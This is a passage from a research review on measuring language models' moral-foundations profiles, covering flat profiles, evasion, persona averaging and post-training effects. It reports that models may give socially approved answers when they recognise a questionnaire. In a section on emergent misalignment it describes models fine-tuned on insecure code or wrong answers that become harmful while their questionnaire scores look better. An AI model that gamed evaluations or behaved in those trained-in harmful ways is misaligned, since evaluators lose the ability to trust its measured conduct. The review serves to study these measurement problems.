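A grader can also mistake evasion for even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-5 as the grader, and that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them looked neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

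### Answers that look good

Social desirability is the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. A model that recognizes a questionnaire may also give the answers that people would approve of. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ considerably in how much they favor such answers.

A model that gave the answers most likely to win approval would have a different profile from a neutral model. It would rate compassion and justice near the top rather than in the middle, because they are widely admired. Loyalty and respect for authority also sound like virtues when described in general terms. The profile would be flat and high if the model endorsed these too, but steep if it rated them low because some readers would find them old-fashioned.

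Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found high default scores on all five foundations. This fits a model choosing admirable answers, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, would also raise every score. Reverse-keyed items would help to distinguish the two, because a model choosing admirable answers would reject callous statements that an acquiescent model would accept. To test whether recognizing a questionnaire changes the answers, researchers could put the same moral considerations into an ordinary request for advice and see whether the model gives them the same weight.

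### Evidence that training makes answers firmer

Preference training doesn't necessarily make a model noncommittal. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) tested 28 models on about 1,400 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Half the dilemmas had a clearly better answer, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The other half were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. The study phrased the question three ways and presented the actions in both orders.

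Most models chose each action about half the time on the ambiguous dilemmas. But four large commercial models, all with extensive preference training, usually favored one action, still chose it when the phrasing changed, and tended to agree with one another. Shi and Scherrer suggest that preference training may create strong preferences even where common sense has no clear answer.

That survey took place in May 2023, before Anthropic began training the neutrality traits and before OpenAI first published its Model Spec, so later training may have changed the result. The models also had to choose one of two actions, so a model that gave firm answers there could still pick the middle of a six-point scale.

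A model can answer with high certainty on a rating scale and still be evasive. Shi and Scherrer interpret answers as a fixed opinion when they stay the same across repeats and phrasings. A model that always answers 3 on contested items would meet that standard, even if it had only learned to avoid those topics.

Models can also give flat answers without post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got nearly uniform answers from models that had no instruction training and were probably answering at random.

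### Telling evasion from a sincere middle position

Researchers can start by comparing contested and uncontested items within the same foundation. For each item, they calculate how far the rating is from the middle of the scale, and then subtract the average for contested items from the average for uncontested ones:

neutrality gap = average distance from 2.5 on uncontested items − average distance from 2.5 on contested items

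Without the math item, the gap in the invented ratings at the start of the section is 1.5 for the evasive respondent, 0 for the moderate and constant respondents, and −0.5 for the definite one. People from different political groups should decide which items are contested before anyone looks at the model's answers. A large gap shows that the model answers contested items differently from the others, but it could still be undecided about them.

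The next step is to remove the reason for staying neutral. Anthropic allows operators to turn off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice, and a researcher could give a similar instruction without suggesting which side to take. An evasive model's answers should then move away from the middle, and in the same direction across several wordings. The answers of a model that picks sides at random would also leave the middle, but their direction would vary between repeats. A sincerely moderate model's answers should stay about the same.

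The instruction might create the answer, since a model told to debate may play an opinionated character. Uncontested items, such as compassion and respect for authority, provide a check. If their ratings also become more extreme, the prompt has probably changed the model's general style and not just revealed a withheld opinion.

Free-text explanations can also help distinguish sincere middle ratings from evasion. A sincere middle rating should come with reasons about the item, such as that men and women should have equal rights but some traditional roles are worth keeping. A reply that an AI shouldn't take sides is a reason for not answering. Explanations are weaker evidence than changes in the ratings, because a model can learn to produce thoughtful-sounding reasons for any rating.

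To find out whether post-training caused the middle ratings, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it. First-token scoring would make this possible even if the earlier version didn't follow instructions well. The earlier version would also have to pass the attention checks, because a change from random guessing to consistent middle ratings wouldn't show that there had ever been a definite position for post-training to hide.

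## Flat profiles from diverse training data and averaging

Language models learn from text by people of many countries, religions and political views, and a flat profile could reflect that variety. This explanation assumes both that a model can express each of the moral outlooks in that text and that it blends them all into one intermediate answer, but a model could do either without the other.

### Sampling from a mixture or reporting its mean

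The people who wrote the training text can be treated as a mixture of populations, each with its own way of answering. For one questionnaire item:

probability of rating r = w₁ × P₁(r) + w₂ × P₂(r) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(r)

mean rating = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + … + wₙ × mₙ

Here w₁ is the first population's share of the text, P₁(r) is the probability that one of its members gives the rating r, and m₁ is its members' average rating. The shares add up to 1.

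Suppose half the writers would give an MFQ-2 item on chastity a 5 and the other half a 1. The table shows three ways a model might answer.

| Model | Probability of 1 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from the mixture | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Blends the populations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Adopts one population's view | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | 0 |

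First-token scoring gives the sampling model and the blending model the same rating, although the first never outputs 3 and the second always does. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at each digit's probability or at repeated samples.

Asking each item in a new conversation makes the sampling model look even more like a blend. A person from one of these populations would answer all six purity items with 5s or all six with 1s, but the model in effect draws a new person for each item. Its purity score therefore averages 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.82 (2 ÷ √6), and it gives six matching answers only about 3% of the time. Andersen and Dichas encountered a version of this problem when they sampled whole questionnaires from their models' probabilities for single items, and the correlations between items fell toward zero.

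Training on varied text does not by itself teach a model to average the answers in it. In the initial stage of training, a model learns to assign high probability to the text that comes next. If half the texts continue with a 1 and half with a 5, the best prediction is 50% for each. A model that always predicted 3 would do badly, because none of the texts continue with a 3.

Later training could teach a model to blend views if raters dislike distant views more than they like matching ones. Suppose two raters hold views of 1 and 5, and each rater's dissatisfaction is the square of the answer's distance from their own view. Their average dissatisfaction is 4 for an answer of 3, and 8 for an answer of 1 or 5. But if the raters approve only of exact matches, an answer of 3 pleases neither.

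### Whether averaging can flatten a profile

Even a model that did blend its sources would not necessarily have a flat profile. The gap between two foundations in a weighted average is the weighted average of the gaps:

gap in the blend = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + … + wₙ × gapₙ

If one population scores 1 point higher on care than on purity and another scores 2 points higher, the gap in any blend of the two is between 1 and 2 points. Averaging reduces the gap to zero only if some populations score higher on purity than on care.

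The Norwegian averages combine the scores of 1,282 people, some of whom must have cared more about authority than about fairness. Care and fairness still averaged about 5 to 7 points higher than the binding foundations on the 6–36 scale. Averaging the mean scores of American liberals and conservatives with equal weight also leaves a gap of 1.1 points between the highest and lowest foundations on the 0–5 scale.

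Atari and colleagues provide a broader test, with average MFQ-2 scores from 19 countries, based on 3,902 people. Authority scores higher than care in Peru, Mexico and Colombia, though only by a hundredth of a point in Colombia. Loyalty scores slightly higher than care in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Peru. But purity and equality both score lower than care in all 19 countries.

The table shows three blends calculated from the country averages. The ranges are calculated before rounding.

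| Population | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 | 1.18 |
| 27% Ireland, 73% Peru | 3.73 | 2.71 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 2.87 | 1.03 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.01 | 3.28 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 3.91 | 3.74 | 0.74 |
| Switzerland | 3.95 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
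| Half Emirates, half Switzerland | 3.98 | 3.28 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 0.71 |
| All 19 countries equally | 3.96 | 3.00 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.19 | 0.95 |

Care is 0.52 above authority in Ireland and 0.19 below it in Peru, so care and authority are equal in a blend of the two countries with 27% Irish respondents. Equality and purity remain far lower because they are low in both countries. Averaging all 19 countries barely flattens the profile either, reducing the range from an average of 1.09 in individual countries to 0.95 in the blend.

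Care is at least 0.68 above equality in every country, so no weighting of these 19 national averages can produce a range below 0.68. Three of the profiles in Aksoy's study are flatter than that: GPT-4o-mini in Arabic (0.46) and Farsi (0.57), and Llama 3.1 in Spanish (0.51). Blending these national averages therefore can't fully explain those profiles. However, the sample doesn't include the United States, China or India, and groups within a country can have flatter profiles than its average.

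GPT-4o-mini's flat Arabic profile might instead reflect the views of a single population. People in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates give high scores to everything except equality, and their national profiles have ranges of 0.74 to 0.92. A model that had learned these views from Arabic text would have a flatter profile in Arabic than in English without averaging over cultures. But the other models in Aksoy's study don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 has a range of 2.39 in Arabic, and MistralNeMo's Arabic scores average 2.03, while the four national profiles average between 3.8 and 4.2.

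A model could also blend caricatures instead of real outlooks. In the study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, models playing detailed conservative characters rated authority and purity far higher than actual conservatives do. When those scores are averaged with the models' answers under a liberal prompt, the highest and lowest foundations differ by 0.84 points on the 0–5 scale. The same average for real liberals and conservatives has a gap of 1.1 points. Exaggerated differences cancel out more completely, so a flatter blend isn't necessarily a more accurate picture of people.

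### Flat profiles that a researcher creates

Researchers often average results over models, languages or personas before they draw a profile. This can produce a flat profile that no single run had. Costa and colleagues publish scores for three of their 100 personas, averaged over their 15 models, and two of these personas lean in opposite directions.

| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Range |
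|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 0.97 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 1.71 |
| Average of the two | 4.16 | 4.14 | 4.35 | 3.88 | 3.72 | 0.64 |

One persona gives the most weight to authority and purity, and the other to loyalty and fairness. Their average scores resemble those of someone who cares strongly about all five foundations, but neither persona answered that way.

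Averaging over the 15 models without a persona barely flattens the profile, because most of them lean the same way. Their individual ranges average 2.59, and the averaged profile has a range of 2.46. The main detail lost in the average is GPT-4.1 Nano's much flatter profile.

An average over languages can mislead even when averaging has not flattened the profile. In Aksoy's data, GPT-4o-mini has two uneven profiles and two nearly flat ones across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. The average of the four has a range of 1.20, which describes neither pair.

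A simple way to measure how much averaging flattens profiles is to report the average of the individual profiles' ranges next to the range of the average profile. The range of the average profile can never be larger, and the difference between the two figures is the flattening. It is 0.13 for the 15 models and 0.70 for the two personas. The same check would show whether the high, stable Chinese profile that Farid and colleagues describe was present in each model or came from averaging models that leaned in different directions.

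### Models that answer as different people

There is fairly strong evidence that models can voice different outlooks. Some of it comes from the 100-persona experiment by Costa and colleagues. In that experiment, susceptibility measures how much ratings vary between personas, and robustness measures how little they vary between repeated answers. If two personas average 4 and 2 on an item, its susceptibility is 1. If repeated answers typically vary by 0.1, robustness is 10. A model that gave every persona the same answer would have a susceptibility of zero.

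Susceptibility was between 0.66 and 1.04 for all 15 models, so changing the persona typically moved a rating by most of a point. Persona 25 had an average purity score of 4.40, compared with 1.02 for persona 86. GPT-4.1 Nano had the flattest default profile, but its susceptibility of 0.72 was close to the average of 0.78, so its flat profile doesn't mean it can't give different answers. However, susceptibility also includes shifts that raise or lower every rating together, and it doesn't measure whether real people like the persona would answer that way.

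In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, national pride and trust in others, and had a model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. The model then answered the MFQ-2 as each persona. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with the cultural variables, while scores for care, equality and proportionality varied much less. Loyalty depended mainly on national pride, and purity on religiosity.

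Real people show some of the same pattern. In the 19-country data, nonreligious people average 2.45 on purity and Muslims 3.94, but the two groups differ by only 0.46 on care. The test was also easy because the persona descriptions stated how religious or patriotic the character was. A model could raise its loyalty ratings for a proud patriot without much information about any culture. Greco and colleagues also included every combination once, however rare among real people, so averaging over their personas wouldn't give the profile of an actual population.

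*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) used a harder test with less information in the prompt, which named only the person's country. Six open-weight models answered the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, with 50 samples for each country. An analysis of variance compared the differences between countries with the variation among repeated answers. The table shows the number of items on which the countries differed significantly.

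| Model | Items that differed between countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 (13 more had no valid test) |
| Mistral 123B | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 |

Münker concludes that models homogenize moral diversity and regress toward an average moral framework. The number of significant tests supports this only for some models. Mistral 7B shows no sign of distinguishing the countries, because its result is consistent with chance, which would make about two of the 36 items significant at the usual threshold. Qwen2.5 7B distinguished the countries on nearly every item. Across all six models, about two thirds of the tests were significant, although the paper says that most were not.

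The test also can't distinguish blending from noise. Münker reports that Mistral 7B's average scores varied more between countries than those of Llama 3.1 8B, yet far fewer of its differences were significant. Its repeated answers must have varied a lot rather than settling on one intermediate answer. A significant difference may also be small or in the wrong direction.

The paper has two errors or unexplained choices that affect how far to trust it. One is its description of the MFQ-2, which lists fairness and liberty among the six foundations instead of equality and proportionality. The appendix prints the correct items and the results use the correct names, so the mistake is probably only in the description.

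The more serious problem is that seven of the reported mean absolute differences between models and people exceed 4, the largest possible difference between two ratings on a five-point scale. The highest is 4.79, for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B answering as a Japanese person is 4.34, but Japanese people's foundation scores average 2.73, so even a model that answered 5 to everything would differ by only 2.27 on average. The figures may be sums over several scores, but Münker doesn't explain them, so they are not reliable evidence of how far any model is from people. The counts in the table come from a separate calculation.

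Even a complete failure to distinguish cultures wouldn't make a model's profile flat.

### Low variance without a persona

If a model sampled from a human mixture by default, its repeated answers would vary about as much as different people's answers do. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* by giving GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times, with the settings that produce the most varied answers. Depending on the foundation, the variance of the model's scores was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of the 3,902 people from 19 countries, so its standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller.

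If GPT-3.5 answered each item as a different randomly drawn person, that would explain only a small part of this. Given the reliabilities that Atari and colleagues report for the MFQ-2 in a later sample, independent draws would make the variance of a foundation score three to four times smaller than it is among people. GPT-3.5 was therefore not sampling from anything like the human mixture.

Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeating a prompt to asking one participant the same question many times. The variation between responses reflects the model's confidence in its answer, not how much people disagree. They also found that the correlations between GPT-3.5's foundation scores were quite unlike those in human data, so the small variation in its responses didn't match the ways people differ from one another.

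These nearly identical answers don't necessarily produce a flat profile. In Aksoy's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's English profile had a range of 1.93, which could happen if the model had adopted one population's view.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found a similar narrowing with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, about 32 per dilemma, and compared how often the models and people found the behavior acceptable. The models matched people well when people mostly agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, GPT models differed from people by about 34 percentage points on average.

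On an evenly split dilemma, a model that sampled its verdicts from the human distribution would be off by about 0.10 through chance alone, and one that always gave the same verdict would be off by 0.50. The GPT models' errors fell between these values. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often defaulted to one dominant verdict. This test shows that models often take a side when people disagree, but it can't show whether they would average the differing views on a rating scale, because a yes/no question has no middle option.

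The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models, including the very old GPT-2 and BLOOM, underestimate how much countries disagree on moral questions.

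### How training changes the range of answers

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training and susceptibility mainly to pre-training, the initial learning from text. Robustness varied 33-fold between models, and differences between companies' model families accounted for 96% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Model size made no consistent difference. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold and had no statistically significant link to model family. They reason that companies post-train their models differently but pre-train them on much the same text.

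This is a plausible guess, but they didn't test it by changing either kind of training. Models in a family usually share training text, architecture and serving software as well as post-training, so any of these could cause a family effect. The evidence on susceptibility is weaker still. Family accounted for 54% of the variation, but about 36% would be expected by chance with 15 models in six families. Such a small sample could easily miss a real family effect. Similar post-training at different companies could also make their models similarly susceptible.

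Pre-training doesn't permanently set a model's susceptibility, and further training can change it a lot. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente trained four models on computer code with security flaws, which makes models behave badly in general. Susceptibility on the MFQ-30 rose by 70% on average, and robustness fell by 75%. Training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60%. These results don't refute the original attribution, which concerns differences between ordinary commercial models.

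They also show that higher susceptibility isn't always an improvement. After the insecure training, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. The personas differed more because their answers had become cruder. Costa and Vicente interpret this as damage to the model's ability to represent different characters.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a model's default view from its ability to express other views. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas about cultural values, always rewarding the same side, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the opposite side when prompted to. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched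 the requested view, and extra training on that task alone restored much of the lost ability.

The formula for the ideal result of preference training shows how one view comes to dominate:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. When β is large, a small majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model. Suppose two views start at 50% each and raters slightly prefer one, giving it 0.1 more reward. The preferred view rises to 73% at β = 10 and to 99.3% at β = 50.

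Training of this kind moves a model toward one view rather than toward the midpoint between views, so the resulting profile is flat only if the favored view weighs the moral foundations evenly. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training and don't present it as representative of commercial models, which learn from many objectives at once. But the steep, repetitive profiles of most models are more consistent with a dominant view than with a blend.

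Some researchers are trying to preserve the variety. Pluralistic alignment is the idea that AI training should account for people's different values. In its distributional form, a model's answers should vary in the same proportions as people's. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure failures to do this but few try to correct them. One earlier method by Feng and colleagues applies the mixture formula by combining models of separate communities, weighted by each community's share of the population. The method works only if each model represents its community well.

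Dierking and colleagues instead let a developer specify how often each perspective should appear, then train the model for reward while keeping it close to those proportions. Russo and colleagues change only the prompt, telling the model to use sets of values drawn from the reasons people gave on similar dilemmas. This improved its match with human verdicts by 64.3%, so the models could evidently express more views than they did by default.

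A mean rating of 3 wouldn't show that any of these methods had worked. A distributional test requires the full distribution of answers, and testing whether a model can adopt different outlooks requires persona prompts.

### Evidence from actual training data

None of these studies compared the moral views in a model's pre-training text with its questionnaire profile, so the claim that diverse text causes flat profiles has no direct support. The closest evidence concerns post-training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and the versions from each stage of training.

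The researchers compared two lines of post-training that used the same sequence of methods but different data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct models learned from a broader set of sources. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. After the first stage, the Think model had 62% less variety than the original model, and the Instruct model had 38% less. By the end, both lines had lost about two thirds. Models that skipped the earlier stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

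In the Think line, some of the largest losses of variety were on prompts about contested values, including a 78% drop on one collection. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow data, since two teacher models can't represent the full range of views. The comparison with the Instruct models is imperfect because they started from the first Think model. More similar answers also needn't mean fewer moral positions. The Think model's answers to the same value questions still often contradicted one another, and it is unclear whether this reflects different moral views or just inconsistency.

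That study didn't include a moral questionnaire, but Olmo 3 would be a good model to test with one. Researchers could give the MFQ-2, with attention checks, to the version from each training stage and record the probability of every answer digit. If diverse text produces a mixture of views, the earliest version should spread its probability over opposing ratings on contested items. If post-training then blends those views, the probability should move to the middle of the scale, and if it selects one view, to one side. To test the effect of the text, researchers would also have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of moral outlooks.

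## Whether a profile predicts other judgments and behaviour

A moral profile is useful only if it predicts something besides more answers to the same questionnaire. If a model's profile is flat because it weighs the foundations evenly, it should also weigh them evenly when it judges particular acts, and perhaps when it carries out tasks that raise moral questions. Researchers have looked for links between models' profiles and their judgments, behavior and internal activations.

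### Abstract ratings and judgments of particular acts

Among people, the questionnaire predicts moral judgments moderately well. In the 2015 study that introduced the Moral Foundations Vignettes, people's questionnaire scores explained 17% to 38% of the variation in how wrong they found the violations in the vignettes. Each foundation's score helped to predict ratings of violations of that foundation.

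Nunes and colleagues repeated this analysis with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In each run, a model answered the MFQ-30 and 68 vignettes in one conversation, with the items in random order. Each model did 100 runs with the questionnaire first and 100 with the vignettes first. Of these, 189 were valid for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. The researchers treated every run as a separate respondent and used its five questionnaire scores to predict its vignette ratings.

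| Respondents | Average alpha, questionnaire | Average alpha, vignettes | Variation in vignette ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .74 | .87 | 17–38% |
| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 | 1–6% |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 | 4–10% |

With this many runs, five unrelated scores would explain about 3% of the variance by chance, so the models' scores explain little beyond that. The scores that did predict ratings mostly didn't match the type of violation being rated. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every type of violation, but its care score didn't predict its ratings of either physical or emotional harm.

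Nunes and colleagues call a model hypocritical when the values it endorses in the abstract conflict with its judgments of concrete cases. For example, a model might rate fairness as extremely relevant to moral decisions but judge that copying a classmate's exam answers is not wrong.

But their analysis can't detect that conflict if the model's answers never vary. Suppose a model gives every fairness item a 5 in all 200 runs. It could then consistently call every fairness violation "extremely wrong", which fits those ratings, or "not at all wrong", which contradicts them. The analysis would give the same result in both cases, because without variation there is no correlation to find.

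A correlation requires respondents who differ from one another:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(A × B)

Here A is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that comes from real differences between respondents, and B is the same share for the vignettes. Repeated runs of one model aren't separate respondents, so if the model's values don't change between runs, A and B are both zero, and so is the expected correlation.

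Claude came close to this extreme. With the questionnaire first, it gave each of the 30 items the same rating in all 99 valid runs, so its profile couldn't predict any differences in its judgments across those runs. All the variation in its profile came from the 59 runs with the vignettes first and from the difference between the two orders. If seeing the vignettes first changed both Claude's purity ratings and its judgments, that alone could explain why purity seemed to predict everything.

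GPT-4's result is harder to dismiss because its alphas show that ratings within each instrument rose and fell together from run to run, so something did differ between runs. That difference didn't carry over to the other instrument, even within the same conversation. It may have come only from the first few ratings, which the later ones then matched. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which answers go together within each instrument, but not the shared concepts that would connect the two.

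The study therefore shows that random variation in a model's profile doesn't predict its judgments, but not whether its average profile does. Testing that would require respondents whose average profiles differ, such as many models, or one model playing the 100 personas that Costa and colleagues used. GPT-4.1 Nano would be a good model to include because its MFQ-30 profile is flat. If it weighs the foundations evenly, it should differ from models with steep profiles mainly by rating disloyalty and disobedience more harshly in the vignettes.

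There doesn't seem to be a direct replication on newer models. In separate studies of the two instruments, care and fairness rank highest for most models, but the lowest-ranked foundation differs between studies.

### Prompts that change both scores and donations

In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues tested the behavior of DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3. For each moral foundation, they tried several prompts and chose the one that most raised that foundation's score relative to the others. They then asked the model to donate to the charity Save the Children, replying with lines from an existing collection of donation dialogues. If the model agreed to donate, they offered it five amounts from $10 to $250 and calculated its average donation from the probability of each. They did this 20 times for each prompt.

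| Prompt | What it tells the model about itself | Average donation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | It doesn't like to cause harm | $88 | 35 |
| Fairness | It believes in equity between rich and poor | $108 | 17 |
| Loyalty | It would sacrifice itself for its country | $145 | 6 |
| Authority | It believes in traditional roles | $98 | 36 |
| Purity | It believes some people matter more than others | $112 | 15 |
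| None | – | $93 | 15 |
| Liberal | It is politically liberal | $96 | 8 |
| Moderate | It is politically moderate | $79 | 10 |
| Conservative | It is politically conservative | $24 | 51 |

The spreads must be standard deviations, because the standard error of a $24 average over 20 runs couldn't be more than about $17. On that reading, the $57 gap between the care and loyalty prompts is about seven times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The average under the conservative prompt is low because the model declined to give anything in 7 of 10 runs.

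Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that questionnaire scores are associated with behavior on other tasks, so a consistent bias in the scores may mean a consistent bias elsewhere. But a prompt can change the scores and the donation separately. The loyalty prompt, for example, mentions self-sacrifice, which could make a model more generous whatever weight it gives to loyalty. A link between scores and donations under such prompts is therefore not evidence that a model's scores predict its donations without them.

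Testing whether default scores predict default donations would require many models, each answering the questionnaire and the donation request without a moral prompt. This experiment tested only one model this way, DaVinci2, and its donation didn't look conservative even though its default profile did.

The donation amounts don't fit the theory well either. Conservatives give more weight to loyalty than liberals do, yet the loyalty prompt produced the largest donation and the conservative prompt the smallest. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and cite research in which American conservatives donated more than liberals. They again suspect that the model is caricaturing conservatives. Four of the five foundation prompts also raised the donation above the default, so almost any moral-sounding sentence might have raised it. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt instead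 would have tested this explanation.

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* describes a newer experiment of the same type, which tells models to endorse or reject particular moral values and measures the effect on their political positions. The experiment can show that moral instructions influence political answers, but it has the same limitation for default profiles.

### Models trained to misbehave

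Further training avoids part of this problem because it changes the model itself instead of its instructions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* describes misaligned models made by training three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on code with security flaws. The researchers then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to try to reverse the misalignment.

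The reported MFQ-2 scores use a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Negative scores are on the side that the original models favored when they described themselves, such as care over harm, and zero means no preference. The sign doesn't mean good or bad, and it is hard to interpret for authority because the original models hardly favored either side.

The table averages over the three sizes. The last column is the gap between a model's highest and lowest foundation scores, calculated for each model before averaging.

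| Models | Harmfulness (0–1) | Average MFQ-2 score | Range across foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| After correcting the trivia | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.37 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.48 |

Training on wrong trivia answers and training on insecure code both made the models more harmful, but they moved the MFQ-2 scores in opposite directions. The wrong answers moved the average past zero, while the insecure code moved it further toward the side the original models favored. Someone who saw only the questionnaire results might have concluded that training on insecure code had improved the models' morals.

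The largest model trained on insecure code scores between −0.29 and −0.47 on all six foundations, which is close to full endorsement of everything. The original model leaned the other way on equality and purity, scoring 0.23 on both. Acquiescence or a habit of giving the highest rating would produce such uniform endorsement. Costa and Vicente also found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o's ratings much more extreme. The researchers add that their code-trained models often gave random or off-task answers, and that some MFQ-2 items are ambiguous.

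All six misaligned models have flatter profiles than the models they came from. The mini model trained on wrong trivia answers has the flattest profile. Its ratings had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.19 within each foundation, compared with 0.35 for random ratings. If these figures cover individual ratings, the model mostly gave middling answers rather than erratic ones that averaged out.

A flat profile isn't a useful warning sign for harmful behavior. The most harmful of the six models, the largest model trained on wrong trivia answers, has the widest range (0.58), and the least harmful has one of the narrowest (0.13).

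Asking the models directly how harmful they were worked better. Across 15 original, misaligned and corrected models, their answers correlated at .79 with their measured harmfulness. The training may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful as well as to act harmfully. Even so, the result suggests that the problem is with the moral questionnaire rather than with all self-reports.

### The foundations inside a model

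A flat profile might also mean that a model can't tell the foundations apart. Researchers can check this by looking for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each foundation.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These were seven pairs, each with a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to more than 200 scenarios per foundation, and wrote as many about breaches of ordinary social norms. They recorded the activations at the end of each scenario and calculated a direction for each foundation at every layer:

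direction v = average activations for the foundation − average activations for the comparison scenarios

score of a new text = v · h

They scaled v to a length of 1. The list h contains the activations for the new text, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high score means the text moves the model's activations in the direction of that foundation.

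Yu and colleagues then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. They defined the distance between two groups of posts as the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. In the base models, the distance between a foundation's posts and the social-norm texts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, so all five foundations were detectable before any instruction training. However, the groups overlapped heavily. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, and in the median model a random authority post outscored a random social-norm text about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

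The distances between foundations are more informative about flat profiles. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Purity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and care was also fairly separate. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups care and fairness together. If a model hardly distinguishes loyalty from authority, similar scores on the two are no evidence that it gives equal weight to two separate concerns.

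*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Each probe learned to separate 32 sentences about one moral foundation from 32 neutral sentences with similar length, structure and topic. Its weights form a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

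The study covered six foundations, including liberty, in three open base models. The average cosine between the foundations' directions was 0.22 to 0.27, an angle of about 75 degrees. For a comparable set of non-moral concepts, it was 0.013. The foundations' directions are therefore related but distinct inside the models. Reblitz-Richardson notes that what they share might be emotional charge rather than morality as such. Each probe's 2,049 parameters were also fitted to only 64 sentences, and the resulting noise probably makes the directions look less alike than they are.

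The two studies disagree about which foundations belong together. Yu and colleagues found that care and purity were the most separate foundations, while Reblitz-Richardson found that they were the most consistent pair. The studies used different models, texts and measures, so either result may depend on the method. Neither study found the division into individualizing and binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's test could hardly have detected it, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which made 0.10 the lowest possible p-value. But Kirgis also found that care and fairness didn't rise and fall together in models' vignette ratings.

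### Distinct representations and flat answers

A model can represent the foundations distinctly and still give them all the same score, because recognizing a moral concern is different from giving it weight. A simplified formula for the rating of one item separates the two:

rating = c + w × s

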